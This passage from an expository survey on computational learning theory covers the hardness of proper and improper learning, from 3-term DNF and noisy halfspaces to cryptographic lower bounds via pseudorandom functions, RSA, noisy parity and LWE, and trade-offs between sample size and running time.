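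A proper learner can therefore test whether a graph has a 3-colouring. In the example, the test draws each of the nine strings with probability 1/9 and sets ε = 0.1. A formula that got even one string wrong would have an error of at least 1/9, which exceeds ε, so a successful learner has to get all nine right. The test runs the learner for its permitted number of steps and checks the output against the strings. If the graph has a 3-colouring, the learner finds a fitting formula with probability at least 1 − δ. If it has none, no three-term formula fits and the check always fails. For larger graphs, ε has to be smaller than one divided by the number of strings, but 1/ε can still be polynomial in the size of the graph. A polynomial-time proper learner would thus solve 3-colouring, and hence every problem in NP, in randomised polynomial time.

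The proof uses specially constructed distributions, and Pitt and Valiant acknowledge that learning may still be feasible for natural ones. They also show that, for k ≥ 4, learning k-term formulas remains hard even if the learner can use up to 2k − 3 terms.

### An easier form for the same rules

The reduction no longer works if the learner can be improper. Joining vertices 1 and 4 as well adds the negative example 0110. Every vertex is now joined to every other, so the graph needs four colours and no three-term formula fits. But another simple rule does fit. It requires at least one of each edge's two variables to be 1. This rule labels the strings correctly for any graph, so a learner that can output it could pass the check every time, and passing would not show whether the graph has a 3-colouring.

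This rule is an AND of ORs. A *3-CNF formula* (conjunctive normal form) is an AND of any number of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. Every three-term DNF formula has an equivalent 3-CNF formula, with one clause for each way of picking one condition from each AND. The clinic's rule becomes eight clauses, the first of which is "fever or chest pain or over 80". Every clause contains a condition from each AND, so if any AND is true, every clause is true. If all three ANDs are false, each has a false condition, and the clause made from those three conditions is false.

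3-CNF formulas are easy to learn because each possible clause can serve as a new attribute. With 100 variables and their negations, there are 200³, or 8 million, ways to write a three-part clause. The elimination method for conjunctions then applies as before, with these clauses in place of single conditions. Positive examples never violate the target formula's clauses, so those clauses all remain, and the resulting formula rejects every negative example. This formula may not be equivalent to any three-term DNF formula, so the learner is improper.

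The larger class raises the bound on the number of examples. Each of the 8 million clauses is either in the formula or not, which allows 2^(8,000,000) formulas, and the bound is

(8,000,000 · ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 examples.

This is about 17,000 times the 6,684 examples the slow learner uses. Checking every clause against every example takes at most about 9 × 10^14 steps, or about ten days at a billion steps per second.

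### Comparing two upper bounds

Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a fast learner needs the extra examples. The larger one is very loose because its count of 8 million clauses includes some that are always true and repeats others in different orders. Removing these leaves 1,313,600 clauses and lowers the bound for the same algorithm to about 1.8 × 10^7. Valiant's original analysis of the method would have required 3.2 × 10^11 positive examples, with h set to 100 to obtain 99% confidence.

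Learning *every* 3-CNF formula requires many examples. There are 161,700 strings of 100 bits with exactly three 0s. For each one, the clause made of its three 0 variables rejects that string and accepts all the others, so a conjunction of these clauses can produce any labelling of the strings. The VC dimension of the class is therefore at least 161,700, whereas for three-term DNF formulas it is at most 475. The resulting lower bound on the number of examples applies only to learners that must handle every 3-CNF target. A learner for three-term DNF targets has far fewer possible targets to distinguish, even if it writes its answers as 3-CNF formulas. Servedio notes that a much faster algorithm for formulas with few terms remains conceivable, although after four decades nobody has improved on the n^(O(k)) running time for a constant number k of terms.

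A similar gap in another problem has mostly closed. *The Sample-Computational Tradeoff* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) considers predicting which of two items someone prefers, where the learner is compared with the best ranking of all d items. ERM over rankings needs about d/ε² examples, but finding a near-optimal ranking efficiently is impossible unless RP = NP. An improper learner that treats each pair of items separately is fast but needs about d²/ε² examples. In 2012 Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz found a polynomial-time method that needs only about d · log³(d)/ε² examples, so most of the apparent gap was due to the cruder algorithm. Proving that fast learning requires more examples takes a lower bound for fast learners, and such bounds exist for some other classes.

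### Halfspaces with clean labels

For some classes, an improper learner needs hardly any extra examples. Pitt and Valiant proved that properly learning rules of the form "at least k of these features" is also impossible in polynomial time unless RP = NP. Their example is the rule that an animal is an elephant if it has at least 5 of 12 listed features, such as a trunk and big ears. Each of these rules is a *halfspace*, which multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Here the weights can only be 0 or 1, but the problem becomes easy if the learner can use any weights.

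With arbitrary weights, every labelled example is a linear inequality in the unknown weights. In Servedio's example, a positive case with attributes −2.2, 1.4 and 6 requires

w₀ − 2.2w₁ + 1.4w₂ + 6w₃ ≥ 0,

where w₀ takes the place of the threshold. *Linear programming*, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, finds weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. The class of all halfspaces has VC dimension n + 1, and the "at least k" rules already have VC dimension at least n, since "at least 1 of these features" can pick out any subset of the n cases that have exactly one feature each. The optimal numbers of examples for the two classes therefore differ by at most a constant factor, even though one class is NP-hard to learn properly and the other is easy.

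### Halfspaces with noisy labels

Linear programming relies on the labels being correct. If some are wrong, there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality, and the learner has to choose which inequalities to give up. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (2006), Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues proved that for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even if some halfspace labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. For example, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 5,100 of 10,000 points, even if there is one that is right on 9,900. Getting 5,000 right is trivial, because either a given halfspace or the one with its labels swapped is right on at least half the points. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result in 2006, and their version holds even if all the attributes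 are yes-or-no.

Feldman and colleagues first show that even if some weights satisfy nearly all the equations in a linear system, finding weights that satisfy more than a tiny fraction is NP-hard. They then replace each equation with two inequalities, one that holds if the left side is not much larger than the right and one that holds if it is not much smaller. Weights that solve the equation satisfy both inequalities, while weights that miss by a wide margin satisfy exactly one. The construction has to ensure that misses are this wide, so that weights that miss nearly every equation satisfy about half the inequalities. This gives the 1/2 in the theorem.

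The result concerns the worst pattern of wrong labels. Feldman and colleagues point out that polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces if each label is instead flipped at random with a fixed probability below one half. They also mention that simple methods such as the perceptron, which adjusts its weights after each mistake, seem to cope with noise in practice. Both observations are consistent with the theorem, since real errors may be less harmful than the worst case without being purely random.

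Like the result about colouring, this one applies only to proper learners. The reduction takes a solution to the equations from the weights of the halfspace that the learner returns. If the learner returned a neural network that was right on 51% of the points, there would be no halfspace weights to use, and the equations would be as hard to solve as before. Feldman and colleagues state this restriction explicitly, and they mention an algorithm that competes with the best halfspace under certain distributions by outputting the sign of a low-degree polynomial.

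Researchers later proved hardness for that kind of output too, including in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017). But each such theorem rules out only one form of output. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, therefore consider it unresolved whether a class is efficiently learnable until someone finds a fast algorithm or proves hardness for every form of output. Such proofs exist for noisy halfspaces, but they rest on assumptions that seem considerably stronger than P ≠ NP, such as the assumption about random logical formulas in Daniely's *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015).

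## Classes that stay hard to learn however many examples are given

To prove that a class is hard for every learner, proper or improper, researchers need a problem that stays hard whatever form the answer takes. Cryptography supplies such problems because a cipher has to resist every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time. More data does not remove this kind of hardness, which Blanc and colleagues distinguish from a trade-off, where a fast learner exists but needs more examples than a slow one. Proving a trade-off requires both a lower bound for fast learners with few examples and a fast algorithm that succeeds with more. Proving intractability requires only a lower bound, but that bound has to hold for every number of examples that a polynomial-time learner can read.

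### Telling a cipher from coin flips

A *pseudorandom function family* contains one function f_s for each n-bit key s. Anyone with the key can quickly compute f_s(x), which is a single bit. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish f_s for a random s from a truly random function, whose value at each input comes from a separate coin flip. This must hold even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs.

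A family with 300-bit keys has 2^300 members, so by the bound for finite classes 4,251 examples again suffice for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. Servedio gives a modern form of Valiant's argument from encryption, which shows that no fast learner can reach that accuracy with any number of examples. Suppose one could. Given an unknown function, an attacker could then do the following:

1. Look up the function's value at random inputs and pass these labelled examples to the learner.
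2. Test the rule h that the learner returns on 100 fresh random inputs.
3. Answer "cipher" if h gets more than 75 of them right, and "random" otherwise.

If the function is some f_s, h will probably get about 95 right. If the function is truly random, the fresh labels are coin flips that the learner has never seen, so h gets about 50 right, and the chance that it gets more than 75 right is below one in a million. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart in polynomial time, which contradicts the definition of the family.

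The argument applies to any h that is quick to evaluate, whatever its form, so it covers improper learners. It also covers learners that can request labels for inputs they choose, and it uses the simplest distribution, in which all inputs are equally likely. Its assumption is modest by the standards of cryptography, because pseudorandom families exist if any *one-way function* exists, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs.

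The result shows only that a very large class, all polynomial-size circuits, is unlearnable, so later researchers looked for simpler classes that are also hard to learn. Naor and Reingold, for example, showed that circuits with five layers of majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1, can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain large numbers is hard.

### Formulas and automata

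Kearns and Valiant (1994) used public-key cryptography to argue that some simple classes are hard to learn. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make labelled examples of decryption by encrypting their own messages and labelling each coded message with the original. If a learner could learn decryption from these examples, the eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.

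Servedio illustrates this with a version of the RSA cryptosystem that encrypts x as the remainder when x³ is divided by N, the product of two secret primes p and q. With p = 5 and q = 11, the message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 55. The eavesdropper therefore has an example with case 13 and label 7. Someone who knows p and q can compute the exponent d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3, here 27, and decrypt 13 by taking the remainder when 13²⁷ is divided by 55, which is 7. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to decrypt without the factors. Each rule to be learned maps an encrypted message to one bit of the decrypted message.

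Computing a large power seems to need a deep circuit, which would again make the class very rich. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by including most of the computation in the input. Instead of 13 alone, the learner receives 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, where each number after the first is the square of the previous one modulo 55. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption now only requires multiplying the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers, and 13 · 4 · 36 · 31 does leave remainder 7. This rule is much simpler, but the problem is as hard as before because the learner could have computed the squares itself.

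Circuits whose depth grows only with log n can do this multiplication, and such circuits are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size. If decryption without the factors is hard, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can learn these formulas. Under similar assumptions, Kearns and Valiant proved the same for circuits of majority gates with a constant number of layers, and for *deterministic finite automata*. These automata are machines that read their input one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed list of states they are in.

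Angluin and Kharitonov later extended several of these results to learners that can ask for the labels of examples they choose. The result for automata cannot be extended this way, because Angluin had shown in 1987 how to learn automata quickly with such questions.

### Parity functions

Parity functions are far simpler than a cipher. A *parity function* depends on a secret subset of n yes-or-no attributes, and its label is 1 if an odd number of those in the subset are present. Suppose every attribute of every example is an independent coin flip.

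If all labels are correct, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the secret subset is written as a string of bits c₁c₂c₃, and the examples 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0. Adding the first and third examples gives 001 with label 1, so c₃ = 1. Adding the second and third gives 100 with label 1, so c₁ = 1. It then follows from the first example that c₂ = 0. *Gaussian elimination* does these additions systematically, in about n³ steps for n attributes. With 100 attributes, 110 random examples determine the secret with probability above 99.9%.

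Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability 1/4. The true parity function disagrees with about a quarter of the labels, and every other one disagrees with about half, because two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 2^100 parity functions, 2,366 examples are still enough to distinguish the true function from all the others with 99% confidence. But searching through all 2^100 functions would take about 40,000 years, even at a billion billion functions per second.

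Gaussian elimination no longer works, because adding examples also accumulates their errors. In 2003 Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculated that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

For η = 1/4, a sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time. A sum of 50 labels, which is typical of elimination with 100 attributes, is right with a probability less than 10^(−15) above 1/2.

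Their algorithm therefore uses far more examples than necessary, so that it can find short sums. For 100 attributes it could work like this:

1. Split the attributes into four blocks of 25 and draw 4 · 2^25 examples, about 134 million.
2. Group the examples that agree on the last block. In each group, add one example to all the others and then discard it. Equal blocks cancel, so the last block of every sum is zero.
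3. Do the same for the third block and then for the second. Each round discards at most 2^25 examples, so at least 2^25 remain, all of them zero outside the first block.
4. Look for the string with a single 1 in first place, which turns up with probability about 63%. Its correct label is the first bit of the secret, and it is a sum of only eight original examples, so its label is right with probability 1/2 + 1/512.
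5. Repeat with fresh examples and take a majority vote. Reordering the attributes gives the other bits.

About 1.2 million votes per bit are enough for 99% confidence in the whole secret, which takes some 2.6 × 10^14 examples. A large computer could process that many if they were available. In general, with about (log n)/2 blocks, the number of examples and the running time are both 2^(O(n/log n)). This is barely subexponential, since the exponent is smaller than n only by a logarithmic factor.

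Lyubashevsky (2005) reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), where γ is any small positive constant. His algorithm sums small random sets of the original examples to make a huge number of synthetic ones, then runs the earlier algorithm on those. The synthetic examples are noisier, and the running time rises to 2^(O(n/log log n)). Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) report in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that both algorithms are still the best available after more than 20 years. They matched the two running times for a related task, certifying that no parity function fits a set of random labels well.

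Parity functions are also hard to learn for a large family of methods, even without noise. A *statistical query* (SQ) algorithm receives no individual examples, only approximate averages over the distribution, such as the fraction of cases that have label 1 and attribute 3. Most standard learning methods have an SQ version. Because parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, these averages reveal almost nothing about which one is correct. A theorem that Blum and colleagues quote implies that for 100 attributes, an SQ algorithm needs either more than five billion queries or answers accurate to about one part in five billion. The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but it doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses individual examples.

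### Learning with errors

*Learning with errors* (LWE) generalises noisy parity from arithmetic modulo 2 to a larger modulus q. The secret is a list of numbers, and each example gives a random combination of them with a small error. If the secret is (3, 5) and q = 23, the combination 4 · 3 + 7 · 5 = 47 leaves remainder 1, but an error of 1 would make the label 2. Most hardness proofs use a version in which the learner only has to tell such examples from ones with completely random labels.

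Oded Regev introduced LWE in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024), the current version of a paper from 2005. He showed that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two distinct lattice points to within a polynomial factor. An algorithm that solved typical LWE instances would solve even the worst instances of these lattice problems, so the average-case hardness of LWE follows from a worst-case assumption, though not from P ≠ NP. The known proofs do not extend to noisy parity, where the modulus is 2.

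Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a quantum attack Anthropic published in November 2026 does not immediately threaten this encryption.

### Halfspaces, alone and in combination

A single halfspace is easy to learn from correct labels. An intersection of several, which accepts a case only if every halfspace does, appears to be hard to learn even with correct labels. Klivans and Sherstov (2009) applied the method of Kearns and Valiant to Regev's lattice-based cryptosystems. They showed that an intersection of polynomially many conditions, each comparing a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, can decrypt messages in these systems. Treating every product of two attributes as a new attribute turns these conditions into halfspaces. So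 if finding short vectors in a certain type of lattice is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any constant c > 0. Zhao points out that such an intersection is also a small neural network, with one hidden unit for each halfspace and an output unit that checks whether all accept. These networks are therefore hard to learn too, whatever kind of rule the learner outputs.

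Other authors instead assume that random logical formulas are hard to refute, meaning that no fast algorithm can tell them from formulas that some assignment satisfies. Daniely and Vardi (2021) used a related assumption, about pseudorandom generators, to show that learning is hard even when the number of halfspaces grows slowly. Their result also covers DNF formulas. An improper learner can easily learn formulas with any fixed number of terms, such as three, but under this assumption no polynomial-time learner exists once the number of terms grows with n, however slowly.

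To show that learning a single halfspace is hard when some labels are wrong, Daniely started from random systems of equations modulo 2 in which each equation involves K of the n variables. In a large random system, no assignment satisfies much more than half the equations. He assumed that no fast algorithm can distinguish such a system from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. If an assignment satisfied every equation, Gaussian elimination could distinguish them. In outline, the proof converts equations into labelled examples. A random system produces random labels that no rule of any form can predict, while a nearly satisfiable system produces labels that some halfspace gets almost entirely right. A learner that did noticeably better than guessing in the second case would therefore distinguish the two kinds of system.

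Daniely concludes that even if some halfspace is right on 99.9% of cases, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an accuracy above 50% by any margin of the form 1/n^c.

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion from the assumption that lattice problems are hard, using a continuous version of LWE. The positive examples look like draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in every direction except a secret one, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The negative examples lie in layers halfway between. Someone who knows the secret direction can separate the two sets with a polynomial that changes sign between layers. This polynomial is a halfspace if products of attributes are treated as new attributes. Under the lattice assumption, no fast algorithm can tell either set from ordinary Gaussian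 data without being given the direction.

Two independent assumptions now support this result, and Tiegel's is the better studied. But both proofs construct special distributions, so a learner that can rely on more assumptions about its inputs may do better.

### A halfspace with Gaussian inputs

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the attributes are independent and each has a bell-shaped distribution, but the labels can be wrong in any pattern. About n/ε² examples contain enough information to come within ε of the best halfspace's error. The fastest known method is *polynomial regression*, due to Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. It lists all products of up to k attributes, finds the polynomial in them that is closest to the labels on average, and predicts 1 wherever that polynomial exceeds a threshold. This works because, on Gaussian inputs, a polynomial of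 degree about 1/ε² can approximate the sharp boundary of a halfspace closely enough. There are about n^k products, so with k about 1/ε², the method takes n^(O(1/ε²)) steps and as many examples.

For any fixed ε this is polynomial, a large improvement on the previous case, where no fast learner could beat guessing, but it is still far from practical. With 10,000 attributes and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, a million examples contain enough information, but the method takes 10^400 steps.

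The dependence on ε seems unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, assumed that LWE takes nearly exponential time and proved a lower bound of

n^(Ω(1/(ε√(log n))^α)), for any α < 2,

when ε is somewhat smaller than 1/√(log n) but not so small that brute force is faster. (Ω stands for "at least a constant times".) This almost matches the upper bound. In their construction, space consists of parallel stripes at right angles to a secret direction, and the labels alternate between stripes. A halfspace whose boundary runs along the stripes gets about as many of them right as wrong, but the halves do not cancel exactly, so it has an advantage over guessing of roughly the width of one stripe. With stripes about ε wide, a learner that comes close enough to the best halfspace has to find some of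 this advantage. It can then tell the striped labels from coin flips, which would solve LWE. Tiegel independently proved a very similar bound.

Tiegel also describes an earlier result by Kalai and co-authors that connects regression to noisy parity when the inputs are coin flips. Reducing the exponent from 1/ε² to 1/ε^(2−β), for any β > 0, would give an algorithm for noisy parity that takes about 2^(O(n^(1−β/2))) steps, much faster than Blum and colleagues' algorithm.

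The stripes require a halfspace whose boundary may miss the origin. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard when the boundary must pass through the origin. Under the same assumption about LWE, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the best such halfspace, for any c > 0. The paper also proves hardness for a fairness audit that looks for a group of people, defined by a halfspace, whose rate of favourable decisions differs from that of the population. If LWE is hard, a fast auditor cannot be sure of finding a group with even a 1/poly(n) fraction of the largest difference.

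Learning on Gaussian inputs is much easier if the goal is less demanding. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that polynomial-time algorithms can then achieve an error of at most a constant C times that of the best halfspace, plus ε. If the best halfspace is wrong on 0.1% of cases, such an algorithm is wrong on about C times 0.1%, whereas for arbitrary inputs it could not guarantee an error much below 50%. For someone who wants a good classifier, this guarantee may matter more than the lower bound, which concerns the last small difference from the best halfspace.

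### Neural networks with Gaussian inputs

Benign inputs help less with neural networks. Intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn, but this does not settle whether networks become learnable when the inputs are Gaussian. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) point out in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that a single neuron is learnable on such inputs. The results below concern networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

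Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for three hidden layers, assuming that certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) reduced the number to two, with weights of polynomial size. The proof assumes the hardness of *learning with rounding*, a variant of LWE that rounds each label instead of adding a random error. Rounding always gives the same label for the same input, so a network can reproduce the labels exactly and the hardness does not depend on noise.

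Li and colleagues used the continuous version of LWE to prove that networks with a single hidden layer of polynomial size are hard to learn. The labels in their result have polynomially small Gaussian noise, which is much milder than the arbitrary errors in the agnostic halfspace problem. Neither this theorem nor the one for two layers covers a single hidden layer with noiseless labels.

Zhao stresses that the hardness result for threshold networks does not mean that practical networks are unlearnable, because the result makes no assumption about the data. The Gaussian results show that an assumption about the inputs alone would not be enough to guarantee efficient learning. In noisy parity, too, the inputs are as simple as possible. The difficulty comes from the secret in the labels, and the weights of the hard networks similarly encode a secret.

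## Cases where more examples allow a faster algorithm

Some classes are hard to learn only when examples are scarce, and a larger sample lets the learner skip most of the computation. This isn't true of pseudorandom function families, which stay hard for a fast learner however many examples it has. Blumer and colleagues raised the possibility that more examples could reduce computation in 1989, and the first proof came in 1997.

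### The least running time for each sample size

*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) describes the relationship between the number of examples and running time with a curve, T(m). For a hypothesis class H and a tolerance ε, T(m) is the shortest running time of any learner that, given m examples from any distribution, outputs a rule whose expected error is at most ε above that of the best rule in H. The rule must also make each prediction within time T(m). If m examples are too few for any learner, T(m) is infinite.

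The running time T(m) becomes finite when m reaches the ordinary sample complexity. Beyond that point it cannot rise, apart from the time it takes to read the data, because a learner can ignore examples it does not need. The *computational sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples at which T(m) is polynomial. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron introduced the term in 1997 for learning under a fixed distribution.

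A class has a trade-off if T(m) becomes polynomial only when m is well above the ordinary sample complexity. A cipher has no such trade-off, because T(m) never becomes polynomial.

The fast algorithm is usually easier to find than the lower bound needed to prove a trade-off. A common way to get a fast algorithm is to replace the class with a larger one that is easier to search, which takes more examples because there are more rules to tell apart. Learning three-term DNF formulas as 3-CNF formulas works this way, but nobody has shown that a fast learner needs the extra examples. Another candidate for a trade-off is learning halfspaces whose sharp boundary is replaced by a smooth S-shaped transition of steepness L. About L²/ε² examples are enough for ERM, but the method Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe for it takes about exp((L²/ε²) · log(L/ε)) steps. Searching a larger class by convex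 optimisation takes only about exp(L · log(L/ε)) steps, but it also needs about that many examples. Here too, they had no lower bound to rule out an algorithm that is better in both examples and steps.

### Gaps built from cryptography

Decatur, Goldreich and Ron proved the first complete trade-offs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they constructed classes in which the gap between the ordinary and the computational sample complexity can be arbitrarily large.

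In 2000 Servedio found a trade-off for simpler rules. A *1-decision list* checks single attributes in a fixed order and answers at the first check that succeeds. For example, a clinic might refer every patient with a fever, turn away any remaining patient under 40, and refer the rest. Servedio assumed that *one-way permutations* exist, which are one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings. He then constructed a class of 1-decision lists that a slow learner can learn from a constant number of examples, while every polynomial-time learner needs nearly n. He also constructed a class of decision lists for which a learner can run fast, or can use few examples when few attributes matter, but cannot do both.

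In these constructions, each example contains a little information about the correct rule, and a fast learner combines many examples to reconstruct it. This works only if a correct rule exists, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked for a trade-off in agnostic learning, which does not require one, again assuming that one-way permutations exist.

In one such problem, each input is a pair (r, s) of n-bit strings. Let P be a one-way permutation and let x be the string for which P(x) = s. The label is the parity function with secret x, evaluated at r. The class contains one rule for each n-bit string z. The rule for z gives the correct label if s = P(z) and flips a coin otherwise, so the best rule is the one whose P(z) appears most often in the data.

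With about 1/ε² examples, a slow learner can find the most common s, or one nearly as common, and then search all 2^n strings for x.

With about n/ε² examples, a fast learner can predict labels without finding x. It keeps the examples that contain the most common s, which are all equations about the same x. It then uses Gaussian elimination to predict the label of any new r that is a sum of stored strings. Once the learner has stored k strings, the probability that a new r is not a sum of them is at most n/k, because each such r would add a dimension to the space that the strings span, which can happen at most n times, and such an r becomes less likely as strings accumulate.

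No polynomial-time learner succeeds with only about log n examples. If one did, someone could use it to invert P at a given s. They would draw m random strings r, pair each with s, and guess the m labels by flipping coins. The guesses are all correct with probability 2^(−m), which is one over a polynomial in n when m is about log n. When they are all correct, the learner has a genuine sample, so it returns a rule that predicts the parity function with secret x. The Goldreich–Levin theorem recovers x from such predictions, so P would not be one-way.

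The theorem does not establish what a fast learner can do with between about log n and about n examples. The problem is also agnostic only in a limited sense. Its labels are never wrong, and the only reason no rule is perfect is that each rule covers a single s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the problem synthetic and leave finding a natural one as a major open question.

### Halfspaces on sparse data

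A year later, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, found a trade-off between data and running time for a class that resembles practical tasks. For example, a system that chooses advertisements for search queries may have an attribute for every English word, although each query contains only a few words. The paper treats each example as a list of n entries, at most three of which are non-zero, and each non-zero entry is 1 or −1. The learner's error must be within ε of the best halfspace's, but the learner can output any rule that is quick to evaluate.

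The class has VC dimension n + 1, so about n/ε² examples are enough for a slow learner. The simplest fast learner keeps a table of the most common label for each case it has seen. The number of possible cases grows like n³ (there are 1,313,601 with 100 attributes), so this method needs about n³/ε² examples.

About n²/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner groups the cases by their first non-zero entry. Within a group, that entry adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, so the learner can absorb it into the threshold and then only has to learn a halfspace on cases with at most two non-zero entries. Daniely and colleagues show that a fast learner can do this with about n · log³(n)/ε² examples, by extending the method for predicting which of two items someone prefers. The additional factor of n arises because there are about 2n groups. Their result also rules out a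 large gap for two non-zero entries, so the trade-off starts at three.

The lower bound relies on a conjecture that Uriel Feige made in 2002. A random 3-CNF formula with n variables and 6n or more clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. Feige conjectured that when the number of clauses is a large constant times n, no fast algorithm can accept most random formulas while rejecting every formula that some assignment satisfies or nearly satisfies.

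Feige showed that his conjecture implies a similar one about majority clauses, which are true if at least two of their three parts are true. In a random formula with enough such clauses, no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. Under the conjecture, no fast algorithm can distinguish these formulas from ones in which some assignment satisfies almost three quarters of the clauses.

Daniely and colleagues convert each clause into two labelled examples. With true as 1 and false as −1, the clause "at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₅ are true" gives a positive example with 1, −1 and 1 in positions 1, 2 and 5 and zeros elsewhere, and a negative example with the opposite signs. An assignment of truth values to the variables can then serve as the weights of a halfspace. The weighted sum for the positive example is x₁ − x₂ + x₅, which is above zero exactly when the clause is true, and the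 sum for the negative example is the negation of this. The halfspace therefore labels both examples correctly if the assignment satisfies the clause and gets both wrong otherwise.

If some assignment satisfies almost three quarters of the clauses, some halfspace is wrong on little more than a quarter of the examples, and a successful learner does almost as well. If the formula is random, each label is a fair coin flip, so a learner that has seen only a small part of the formula gets about half of the rest wrong, whatever kind of rule it outputs. Measuring the learner's error on the whole formula therefore distinguishes the two cases.

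The number of examples matters because the formula must have many more clauses than the learner has examples. If the learner uses about n examples, a large constant times n clauses is enough, and Feige's conjecture covers formulas of that length. A learner with more examples requires a longer formula, and longer random formulas are easier to refute. The best refutation algorithm that Daniely and colleagues cite needs about n^1.5 clauses. If refutation is hard for every number of clauses below that, even n^1.499/ε² examples are too few for a fast learner. This stronger assumption still leaves the range between n^1.5 and n² unresolved.

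### A class built from satisfiability

All these lower bounds assume that some problem is hard on typical instances. Blanc and colleagues proved the first trade-off assuming only worst-case hardness. They used *satisfiability* (SAT), the NP-hard problem of finding values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true.

Each rule in the class encodes the solution of one formula φ with n variables, where the solution is the satisfying assignment that comes first in alphabetical order. An *error-correcting code* turns the solution into a string of cn bits, for some constant c. A fast decoder can recover the solution from this string even if a small fixed fraction ε* of the bits are wrong. A case consists of a formula and a position i in the string. The rule for φ labels the case (φ, i) with the i-th bit of φ's encoded solution and gives the label 0 to every case with a different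 formula. If φ has no solution, the rule labels every case 0.

For example, let φ be

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃).

The first satisfying assignment of φ is 011. A simple code that repeats each bit three times encodes this as 000111111, so the rule for φ labels (φ, 2) as 0 and (φ, 5) as 1. Repetition corrects one error in each block of three, but the real construction uses a code that tolerates errors anywhere.

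The class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two cases, it would need a rule that labels both 1, so both would have to contain the same formula φ. But then every rule except the one for φ labels both 0, so the class produces at most two of the four possible patterns.

Without a time limit, a learner needs only one example with label 1, because that example contains the formula. The learner can then find the exact rule by trying all 2^n assignments. If it sees no label 1, it outputs the rule that always answers 0. This rule has error above ε only if examples with label 1 have probability above ε, and in that case the probability of seeing none among m examples is at most e^(−εm). For 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, 93 examples are enough, however many variables the formula has.

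A fast learner can memorise the examples, labelling a new case 1 if that exact case appeared with label 1, and 0 otherwise. At most cn cases have label 1, so the learner has at most 2^(cn) possible outputs, and the bound for finite classes shows that about cn/ε examples are enough. With 300 variables and, say, c = 10, the bound is 41,681 examples. A slow learner needs only 93 examples but may have to try 2^300 assignments to solve the formula, a step the memorising learner skips.

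The remaining step is to show that a fast learner cannot succeed with very few examples. Suppose a learner needs only m examples. It could then be used to solve any formula φ as follows:

1. Pick m random positions in φ's encoded solution, and pair each position with φ to make m cases.
2. The correct labels are unknown, so go through all 2^m ways of labelling these cases, and run the learner on each.
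3. Ask the resulting rule for its prediction at all cn positions, and decode the string of answers into an assignment.
4. Check whether the assignment satisfies φ.

If φ has a solution, one of the 2^m labellings is correct. On that labelling, the learner probably returns a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε* of the positions, and the decoder corrects those errors. If φ has no solution, no assignment passes the check, so the procedure never gives a wrong "yes". The procedure uses only the rule's predictions, so it also works for improper learners.

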